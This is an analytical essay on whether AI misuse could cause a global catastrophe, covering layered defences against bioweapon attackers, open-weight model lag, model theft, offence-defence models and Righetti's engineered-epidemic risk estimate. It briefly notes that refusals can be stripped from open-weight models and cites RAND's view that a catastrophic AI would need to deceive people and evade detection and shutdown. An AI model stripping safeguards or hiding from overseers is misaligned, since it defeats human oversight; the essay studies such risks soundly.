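Someone with an excellent plan still has to obtain materials. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, tracking who has access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to search for gaps. The effect of screening depends on how many suppliers take part and on what they do with a suspicious order. Refusing it delays one customer, and reporting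 it also gives the police a lead.

The police have more chances to discover a plot when more people know about it. If each member has a 10% chance of giving it away, a group of 20 keeps its secret 12% of the time and a pair keeps it 81% of the time. AI could weaken this defence by replacing accomplices, even if it made no technical step easier. If AI Impacts is right that AI will let very few people carry out large projects, the police would have fewer chances to discover large plots.

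The last layer is society's response through hospitals, vaccines, backup systems and emergency repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan call this capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it *resilience*. If an attack succeeds in its first aim, resilience determines whether it kills hundreds or millions.

### How layers multiply

Williams and colleagues asked forecasters how much safeguards would reduce the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic, but the numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. We assume that nobody could carry out this attack without AI.

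| Layer | Share of attackers who get past it |
|---|---|
| Developer's safeguards | 1 in 5 |
| Restricted access | 1 in 2 |
| Checks on materials | 1 in 5 |
| Police | 1 in 2 |
| Society's response | 1 in 10 |

If the layers are independent, getting past one makes an attacker no more likely to get past the next. The shares then multiply, and one attacker in 1,000 causes a catastrophe:

$$\tfrac15 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac15 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac1{10} = \tfrac1{1000}.$$

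No single layer stops more than 90% of attackers, yet together they stop 99.9%.

Now suppose that one attacker in ten is a scientist at a respected laboratory. He gets past the first four layers every time, because the developer approves his account, his questions fit his job, his orders look routine and the police have no reason to notice him. The other nine attackers get past those layers slightly less often than before, so each layer's average stays the same. The chance that a randomly chosen attacker causes a catastrophe rises tenfold, to about one in 100, and almost all of that chance comes from the scientist.

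Someone who tested the layers one at a time would measure the rates in the table in both cases and couldn't tell the two cases apart. An estimate therefore needs evidence about the same kind of attacker at every layer. Multiplying a safeguard's record against bored teenagers by a supplier's record against careless customers gives a number that doesn't apply to any particular kind of attacker.

### Open-weight models

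The main reply to any argument from safeguards is that an attacker can use a model without them. In the table, an open-weight model capable enough for the attack removes the first two layers for everyone. One attacker in 100 then gets through instead of one in 1,000, even if the remaining layers are fully independent of one another.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains why developers permanently lose safeguards when they publish a model's parameters. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, and the developer gives up that control on publication. People can then remove the refusals, share copies and run them on private machines. The developer can't withdraw the model if someone later discovers it is dangerous.

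How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the time since the best closed models were at the same level. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated this lag in May 2026 with an index that combines many tests of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate and a newer one for cyber abilities alone.

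| Published | Source | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | general | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | general | 4 months on average since January |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | cyber, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The Institute also tested them on simulated attacks against whole networks. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. The Institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such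 tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders. Its internal tests through most of 2025 had put the lag behind closed models at 6 to 10 months.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. The AI Security Institute didn't tune the open models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares public and private tests, finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and a model trained this way could score higher than its underlying skill warrants.

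An open model can also be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks. This is consistent with the British figure of four to seven months, because two closed models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps the AI Security Institute had seen, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the models before them. Kimi K3, a newer open model from Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work.

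The AI Security Institute warns that the cyber figures can't be applied to biology, but measures of general ability allow a rough comparison. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 143.4 for Claude Opus 4, one of the models that beginners used in Hong's trial. So the trial's results, which were obtained without safeguards, may now be a fair guide to what beginners could do with a model that anyone can download.

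### What a few months buy

Suppose an open model matches a closed model's dangerous ability $L$ months after the closed model first shows it. If defenders start preparing when the closed model shows the ability and need $T$ months, the world is exposed for $T - L$ months, or not at all if they finish before the open model arrives. A defence that takes six months leaves two months of exposure if the lag is four months, and none if it is seven. A defence that takes three years leaves 32 or 29 months. The disagreement between published estimates of the lag therefore matters a great deal for quick defences but hardly at all for slow ones.

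Companies can update software they run themselves within a few months, and a DNA supplier can change its screening rules, but replacing the computers of a national hospital system takes years. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

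The time also helps only defenders who know about the ability and can use the closed model to prepare for it. If the developer doesn't notice what its model can do, or tells nobody, the delay doesn't help them prepare. Once the open model arrives, the closed model's safeguards no longer restrict access to that ability. If nobody ever completes the defence, a five-month lag prevents five months of risk in a decade, or about 4%.

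Defenders can also run open models privately and adapt them to their own systems, without needing a company's permission. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. They could both be right about different victims, since an AI company can start using a new defensive tool in an afternoon, while other organisations may take longer.

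### Stolen models

Someone who steals a closed model's parameters escapes the developer's safeguards, just like someone who downloads an open model, and doesn't have to wait for open models to become as capable. But the thief has to get past the company's security and then find enough hardware to run the model. A state or a rich criminal group is more likely to do this than a lone actor.

A state that steals a model also has good reasons to keep its copy secret. One theft may therefore give a frontier model to only one government, unless that government sells it or loses control of it. Equivalent open models currently follow several months later, so the thief gains a head start of that length. Theft would matter much more if open developers stopped releasing dangerous models, because the stolen copy might then be the only unprotected one for years.

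The risk from model theft depends on both the chance of a theft and the chance that the copy reaches somebody who wants mass harm. If the first were 10% a year and the second 5%, both invented figures, such a person would obtain a stolen model about once every 200 years. Thieves who already want a weapon, such as a government with a secret programme, need a separate estimate, because in their case the second probability is close to one.

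### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Even if nothing stops attackers from using AI, defenders will have it too. Scholars of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offence-defence balance*. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. AI that makes both sides more productive has roughly the same effect as more investment.

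One of their models concerns software flaws. A system has $N$ flaws, of which the attacker finds $A$ and the defender finds and fixes $D$, each at random. The attacker can exploit only the flaws that the defender has missed, and on average he will have

$$A \times \frac{N - D}{N}.$$

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides always find the same number. When each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. When each finds five, he has 2.5. When each finds nine, the average falls back to 0.9, and when each finds all ten, he has none. More investment helps the attacker at first, because he can find flaws that the defender has missed, and later helps the defender, because fewer missed flaws remain.

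This pattern follows whenever four conditions hold. A fully defended point must be safe, the defender must be able to defend every point by spending enough, the attacker must be able to find gaps until the defender has spent that much, and the whole attack must fail if it fails at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target, ten missiles against ten interceptors leave five missiles to strike on average, and 100 against 100 leave 50, so more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

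For software, the encouraging part of the model assumes that no new flaws appear while people are looking for the old ones. But programmers keep introducing new flaws, and defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. The largest technology companies might manage this, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that many other organisations run their own software, which needs separate investment. The same AI tools might put a large technology company past the turning point while a small hospital had yet to reach it. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention one effect that could help defenders earlier. If both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about.

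*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a newer, less encouraging model, in which the attacker's AI both strengthens his attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect is zero until the defender invests in AI, because he has none to undermine. Measuring the balance between attack and defence early in an arms race can therefore miss part of the attacker's advantage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their second condition shows why defending against them is difficult. Each vaccine covers only one point of attack, and there are far too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine for each. Measures that work against many diseases, such as cleaner indoor air, come closer to full coverage. Defending against pathogens may therefore resemble missile defence if the world relies on vaccines, and defending software if it relies on these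 broader measures.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says it is not very useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is good advice for a government choosing what to fund, but someone estimating the risk still has to know where the balance is for each kind of attack and victim.

### Defences outside the model

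The best-known case for relying on defenders is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). It argues that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Each step of the fraud looks innocent, and only the attacker's own program puts the steps together. A model that refused everything that might contribute to harm would be useless, so Narayanan and Kapoor would leave fraud to email filters, browser protections and staff training, and biological weapons to checks on purchases.

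The argument is very strong for fraud and weaker for mass killing. Millions of people have honest reasons to want a persuasive email, but few have any reason to ask how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and a developer can check who those few are. Much of the routine laboratory work in between does look innocent, and refusing to help with it would mostly obstruct students. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that safeguards create friction for casual attackers. Under the formula at the start of this section, that friction is useful because reducing $b$ reduces the added risk proportionally.

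Second, they argue that restriction can backfire. If developers make models refuse to look for flaws in critical software, defenders lose a tool that determined attackers can build for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that AI developed for defence can also speed up attacks.

The most important reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that defences may lag behind attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that engineered pathogens would multiply while researchers worked on cures, and that an attacker of infrastructure needs only one hole that its defenders have failed to close. Better AI may not remove the lag. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. After a computer has designed a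 treatment, people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this in their 2026 essay. They write that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. When viruses and worms first spread across the internet, the balance was briefly "completely upset", and AI might upset it again. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they admit that governments have done little to prepare, because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, unlike a ban, which requires only one decision.

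They still prefer resilience, since keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands gains a few months at most and depends on a single chokepoint. This is a persuasive reason to choose one policy over the other, although those months could be used to build part of the resilience they want. It is a much weaker reason to expect safety, because a defence the world is able to build may still not be in place on the day of the attack.

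### Which defence fails, and for how long

The vulnerable world hypothesis assumes a weapon with no available defence. A case about AI has to name the existing defences and explain why they fail. The claim that open models have no safeguards explains the failure of two of the five layers of defence. For the other three, the explanation might be that suppliers in some countries don't screen their orders, that two plotters leave the police little to find, and that a vaccine takes a year. Sceptics can check each of these claims, and governments can act on each of them.

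How long a defence fails matters as much as why it fails. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a defender who can spend money on finding flaws before the attacker does or on ending attacks sooner. When attacks are very cheap, the defender in the model does best by spending all the extra money on ending them sooner. Compared with a defender who can only improve at finding flaws, this cuts the expected time under attack by about 60% and the total cost by more than a third. A case that measures only how often attackers get in would miss most of that improvement.

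For a global catastrophe, the relevant period runs from when the ability arrives to when a working defence exists. If the added risk during that period is one in 1,000 per year, the total is a little over one in 1,000 after 14 months and almost 1% after ten years. The sample claim about a lone actor and an epidemic uses 1% as its threshold. The same evidence about models and attackers is consistent with either total, because the difference depends entirely on how quickly somebody builds the defence.

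## Showing how one attack becomes a global catastrophe

An attacker who gets past every defence may still kill very few people. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen. A case for global catastrophe therefore has to show how the harm would keep multiplying after the attacker has finished, a step that writers on AI misuse skip more often than any other.

### Weapons that do not multiply

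Chemical weapons poison people, and radiological weapons expose them to radioactive material. Neither reproduces itself. Twice as much material kills roughly twice as many people at most, and usually fewer, because people flee and some of the material lands where nobody is. An attacker who wants a thousand times as many deaths needs about a thousand times as much material. He also has to make more purchases and deliveries, and probably needs more helpers, any of which might attract police attention.

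AI might make such an attack deadlier, but an attack ten times as deadly as Aum's would kill 130 people, and one a thousand times as deadly would kill 13,000. So these weapons are unlikely to reach the threshold alone, though an attack with one could start a war. Nuclear weapons don't multiply either, but a single one can destroy a city. A state with a large arsenal can therefore reach the threshold without any further mechanism.

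### Five ways for harm to grow

Scientists understand contagion better than any other mechanism that could turn one attack into a global catastrophe. Let $R$ be the average number of people each infected person infects. If an attack infects 100 people and $R$ is 0.9, the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 infections. If $R$ is 2 and nothing slows the disease, the seventeenth round of infections alone reaches 13 million people, without further action by the attacker.

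The disease also has to kill a large enough share of the people it infects. If it kills 0.1% of them, ten million deaths require ten billion infections, which is more than the number of people alive. If it kills 1%, they require a billion infections, or one person in eight. To infect that many people, $R$ has to stay above 1 for a long time, even as people keep their distance and governments respond.

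COVID-19 shows that a contagious disease can do this much damage. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), a research summary from BFI at the University of Chicago, attributes 7 to 13 million excess deaths and nearly $14 trillion in lost output to the pandemic. Those figures put it above the $10 trillion threshold and possibly above ten million deaths.

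Infrastructure failures can spread too. A power cut can stop water pumps and telephone networks, and a hospital without water may have to close. Ten initial failures lead to about 20 in total if each causes an average of 0.5 more, and to about 100 if each causes 0.9. But engineers can repair a pump or disconnect a damaged line. For ten million people to die, failures would have to spread faster than engineers could repair them, over a huge area, until people ran out of water, food or medicine. The economic losses could reach $10 trillion with far fewer deaths.

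If an attack escalates into war, the attacker doesn't need the means to kill millions, because governments supply the weapons. But some government has to blame another, retaliate and keep fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a related route, in which automated systems could miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* outlines six ways AI in or around nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. War could cause more deaths than any other mechanism here except contagion, but leaders would have several chances to stop fighting, whereas a virus can keep spreading without anyone's consent.

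An attacker could also launch many attacks at once. If each killed 1,000 people, it would take 10,000 attacks to kill ten million. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so one flaw in a widely used product could expose millions of computers on the same day. Physical weapons are harder to multiply. The same chapter on military AI covers swarms of autonomous weapons and the barriers to using them. If each weapon killed one person, an attacker would need ten million that worked. If the attacks were spread out over time, defenders who learned from the first hundred might be able to stop the rest.

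Finally, a group that gains lasting control of a country can do harm for decades. If its violence and neglect cause 500,000 deaths a year, the total reaches ten million after 20 years. The group would have to hold power against its rivals for that long and rule badly enough to cause that many deaths. Anyone making this case should also state whether 20 years of misrule count as one event.

### How quickly large events become rare

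Even when a mechanism exists, most events stay small. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. The simplest version is a power law, which gives the probability that an event kills more than $d$ people:

$$P(D > d) = \left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^a.$$

Here $D$ is the number of deaths, $m$ is the death toll of the smallest event counted, and the exponent $a$ sets how quickly larger events become rare. Suppose we count every epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people and want to know what share kill more than ten million. Then $m/d$ is one in 1,000. That share is 0.1% if $a$ is 1 and about 3.2%, roughly thirty times as high, if $a$ is 0.5.

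It changes the average even more. The table treats 8 billion deaths as the maximum.

| Exponent $a$ | Chance that an event kills over 10 million | Average deaths per event | Share of expected deaths from events over 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001% | 20,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 146,000 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 17.9 million | 98% |

Without a maximum, the average would be infinite for any exponent of 1 or less, because the formula would allow events that kill more people than exist. For this reason, *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) calls it absurd to calculate averages from a power law with no maximum.

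Researchers also disagree about whether epidemic death tolls follow a power law. Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19, and called the distribution of deaths "extremely fat-tailed", meaning that its upper end is a power law. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the data and found that a power law may fit, but that other distributions could fit equally well. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) proposes one alternative, a truncated log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll roughly follows part of a bell curve. This distribution also allows for enormous epidemics, but their probability eventually falls faster with size than under a power law. Because so few very large epidemics are on record, distributions that fit the data about equally well can give different probabilities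 for the largest epidemics.

### What four centuries of epidemics show

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled a larger set of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured each epidemic's *intensity*, or deaths per year as a share of the world's population. A single curve fitted the intensities across many diseases and almost four orders of magnitude, and its upper end is a power law with an exponent of 0.71.

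The exponent of 0.71 describes an epidemic's intensity, not its total deaths, so we can't put it into the formula and conclude that ten million deaths has a 0.7% chance. The power law also holds only above about 0.03 deaths per 1,000 people per year, which is 240,000 deaths a year in today's population. Below that level, the curve falls more slowly. If we start the formula at the lowest intensity on the curve, about 8,000 deaths a year today, it gives a 0.6% chance that an epidemic reaches ten million deaths a year, while the full curve gives about 2.7%.

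The shape of the curve stayed roughly constant over the centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. So the chance of a very large epidemic depends heavily on how often epidemics begin. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920 would occur on average once every 91 years under the conditions when it struck, and about once every 400 years under today's. If new diseases emerged three times as often, today's interval would fall to 127 years.

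They estimate that an epidemic with COVID-19's recorded intensity occurs on average once every 59 years. Interpolating between their figures, an epidemic that kills ten million people in a single year occurs roughly once every 140 years, and one that kills ten million over three years occurs about once every 70. *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) drew on this work to estimate expected losses from future pandemics at $800 billion a year.

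Marani and colleagues fitted the curve only to epidemics up to 1945, and left out those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. The curve therefore describes how diseases behave largely without modern medicine, and may overestimate how many people a similar disease would kill now.

### Would a deliberate epidemic be larger?

There are reasons to expect a deliberate epidemic to be larger than a natural one. In nature, a disease that becomes deadlier often spreads less easily. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* points out that biotechnology might let somebody combine traits that rarely evolve together. An attacker could also start outbreaks in several places, leaving governments less time to contain the first.

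But a deliberate epidemic could easily be smaller. Every disease in the historical record spread between people, whereas an attacker may release something that doesn't. He can make mistakes he can't discover beforehand, and a government that suspects an attack may respond faster than it would to an unexplained illness. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each. Most stayed local, but one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

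*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* also extrapolates from past terrorism, using an exponent of 0.5 for biological and chemical attacks and assuming one attack a year. This gives one attack with ten million deaths in about 3,000 years. But the exponent seems to describe casualties, not deaths, since one of the examples is Aum's attack, which injured far more people than it killed. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the paper's main count, the anthrax letters, killed anybody. If we count only attacks that kill at least one person, the estimate becomes one in about 130,000 years.

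Neither answer deserves much trust. The formula assumes that small and large attacks come from the same process, but anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so sending more letters wouldn't start an epidemic. Extrapolating from weapons that don't spread assumes the mechanism that a case for catastrophe needs to show.

Righetti avoids this problem by estimating the mechanism separately. He estimates that an attempt by a capable lone actor has about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, with a 90% interval of 10% to 40%. If it does, his central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, with an interval of 100,000 to 10 million. These estimates imply about a 5% chance that such an epidemic kills more than 10 million people, and so about a 1% chance that an attempt does.

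The 5% is close to the 3.2% that the power law gives with an exponent of 0.5, but the two estimates describe very different epidemics. Under the power law, half of all epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people kill fewer than 40,000, while Righetti expects a typical one to kill millions. His figures are also judgements about an event that has never happened, so the similarity does little to confirm either estimate.

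Fictional scenarios are even weaker evidence. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a February 2025 exercise for senior leaders in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus. It infected more than 850 million people, about one in ten worldwide, and killed 60 million, about 7% of those infected. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but it can't show how likely those numbers are, because the organisers chose them.

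### Working back from extinction

Another way to look for a mechanism is to start with the outcome and ask what could cause it. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon did this for RAND in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their hypothesis, which one convincing scenario would refute, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

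Vermeer explains the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They examined three scenarios:

1. **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans live in too many places and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
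2. **Engineered pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill a larger share, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
3. **Malicious geoengineering.** Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons could make the Earth uninhabitable. Like a chemical weapon, such a gas doesn't multiply, but the atmosphere carries it everywhere.

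The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team, who could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. They called geoengineering a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental. They also considered that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people to cause extinction if someone then used nuclear weapons against the surviving population centres.

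They concluded that in all three scenarios an AI would need four capabilities: to have extinction as its objective, to gain control of key physical systems, to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection, and to keep operating without human maintainers. They also found that extinction was implausible unless somebody intended it, and that even then the attacker would have to overcome major constraints. Vermeer opposes halting AI development over this risk. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent warming gases, improving pandemic surveillance and researching AI safety.

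The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, replied that the RAND team had been far too confident. It saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods humans had thought of. It also argued that an AI could take control first and kill people later, by any means and over any length of time. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population.

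The first objection limits what RAND can conclude, because failing to find a workable scenario would be weak evidence that none exists, especially after a search of only three methods. The second raises a mechanism that RAND largely left out, lasting control, which removes the need to kill everyone at once. But the Rotterdam example is weaker support than it seems, because the Germans had already invaded and could bomb more cities, so the surrender depended on an army as well as on those deaths. An AI, or a group using one, would need some comparable way to make people obey.

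### From extinction to ten million deaths

RAND's most reassuring findings concern survivors, but a global catastrophe can leave 799 people in every 800 alive.

| Scenario | RAND's finding on extinction | What ten million deaths would require |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | no plausible way for AI to cause it | about 830 deaths per warhead if 12,000 exploded |
| Pathogens | the team could not rule it out | a disease that kills one person in 800 |
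| Geoengineering | a true threat, but AI's role is unclear | much less warming than would make the Earth uninhabitable |

The hypothetical disease that leaves 800,000 survivors would have a death toll almost 800 times the threshold. So an argument that AI can't cause extinction is not evidence that it can't cause a global catastrophe. RAND's scenarios also don't establish that AI misuse could cause one, because the team did not try to estimate how likely any attacker was to cause that much harm.

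The RAND team also assumed that the AI itself pursues extinction, which greatly affects which of the four capabilities it needs. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026) reports that AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could cause such a disaster by itself. A person who misuses AI can make up for many of these weaknesses. He already has the objective, and he can handle equipment, hire helpers and do much of the planning. He also doesn't need an AI that can survive without maintainers, because most of humanity would still be alive to run the power stations.

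In a passage quoted by the Existential Risk Observatory, the RAND team considers it plausible that various human actors could one day attack with a novel pathogen. This is more relevant to misuse than the findings about extinction, but it doesn't show how much AI would help or how many people would die. An attacker would still have to avoid detection and find a way to make the harm grow. A chemical weapon could harm only the people it reached, even if the attacker had every other capability on RAND's list.

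## Worked example: an engineered epidemic

The steps described so far fit together in a single calculation, and the fullest published attempt at one is Righetti's model of lone actors who start epidemics. For each group of people he multiplies six numbers:

$$A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D.$$

$A$ is the number of people in the group and $L$ is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory. $O$ is the share of them who could also manage everything else, such as avoiding the police. $R$ is the attempt rate, $E$ is the chance that a capable attempt causes an epidemic of more than 10,000 deaths, and $D$ is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

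There are about 150,000 biologists with doctorates. Of these, 30,000 (20%) could do the laboratory work, and about two thirds of those, or 20,000, could also manage the rest of the work. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, this group makes one capable attempt every 166 years. One attempt in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic from this group is about 0.12%.

### The baseline and the AI scenario

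In Righetti's main scenario, "AI Lab & Ops Coach", AI teaches people the laboratory work and helps them plan the rest, and nobody has added new safeguards. Where AI changes a number, the table gives the baseline first and the AI scenario second.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
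| Succeed operationally | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempts per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attempt causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

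Adding the three groups gives a yearly chance of about 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%. His figures differ slightly because he ran a simulation that draws each number at random from a range, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. His 90% intervals are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to about 13% with AI.

The table has 52,000 capable graduates at baseline, while Righetti's more detailed estimate is 100,000. The larger figure is probably an average pulled up by a few very high values.

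AI also changes who the likely attacker is. Biologists account for about three quarters of the baseline risk but only a fifth of the risk in the AI scenario, where science graduates account for 60%.

In one row of his summary table, Righetti misleadingly describes the operational percentages as people who "would still be caught or stopped", but he treats them as people who succeed in his text and arithmetic. If that description were right, novices would be better than trained biologists at getting past the police. The baseline would hardly change, but the AI scenario would come to about 2.4%, more than twice what he reports.

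The summary table also lists an operational rate of 33% for graduates and everyone else, while the detailed tables list 26%. With 33%, the AI scenario comes to 1.4%. Righetti's text mentions raising the novices' rate to 50%, which would bring the AI scenario to 2.0%. The table above uses 26%, which comes closest to his published results.

### Where the added risk comes from

Righetti ties the scenario to two feasible tests. In a three-month randomised trial, AI would have to raise the share of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory by ten percentage points. Graduates using AI would also have to write attack plans that judges scored at 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

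The planning help changes nothing in the table because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel. He expects AI to make people better at the operational steps, but he also expects the newly capable graduates to be less talented than those who would have succeeded without help.

We can see what drives the increase by making his other changes one at a time.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic afterwards |
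|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.16% |
| Graduates able in the laboratory rise from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists able in the laboratory rise from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Everyone else able in the laboratory rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and everyone else try twice as often | 1.14% |

The laboratory trial would measure only the graduates' improvement, which supplies about a third of the added risk. Nearly half comes from the doubled attempt rates, which are a guess. Doubling the attempt rates before the other changes would have added only 0.04 points. Doubling them after the other changes adds ten times as much, because by then far more people are capable of making the extra attempts. Righetti considers interactions like this hard to measure and warns that ignoring them could lead to a large underestimate.

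The AI models of mid-2025 probably did not meet the laboratory condition. A rough calculation from the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that AI changed the completion rate for the core tasks by between −9 and +6 percentage points (95% interval), which excludes a gain of ten points.

A trial could overstate the effect on real attackers, because it pays people to keep going. Righetti assumes that only about a third of those who put a month into an attempt would last three months, yet he seems to add the full ten points for all graduates. If only that third benefited, about 4% of graduates would be capable in the laboratory instead of 11%, and the total would be 0.7% a year. Someone who kept going for a year might gain more than ten points, which would offset part of that reduction. He also says AI would have to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months, because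 few would carry on for longer.

### Why the expected deaths don't multiply out

Multiplying the yearly chance of an epidemic by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 deaths a year at baseline and 28,000 with AI. Righetti reports 2,000 and 14,000, about half as many.

The difference arises because he reports the median of his simulation, the result that half the runs fall below, whereas expected deaths are normally an average. If three runs gave 1,000, 2,000 and 30,000 deaths a year, the median would be 2,000 and the average 11,000.

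Righetti's range for the deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. Under the lognormal distribution he uses, half of all epidemics kill fewer than a million people, but the mean is about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million in his table. Multiplying by 2.5 million therefore uses the mean death toll, while the death toll per epidemic in the median run is closer to the median.

A government comparing this risk with other causes of death needs the average. Fitting lognormal distributions to Righetti's published intervals gives roughly 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with AI. These figures exceed even the simple products because the yearly chance of an epidemic is skewed too. In some runs, many people are capable and many of them try, which pulls up the average.

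Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion and says the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". But every epidemic in his model kills enough people to meet that definition, including those that would happen without AI, so it can't be used to judge whether 12,000 additional deaths a year is too many. He concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction".

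### The chance of ten million deaths

Righetti doesn't estimate the chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people. We can derive that chance from his figures, but the arithmetic and its assumptions are ours.

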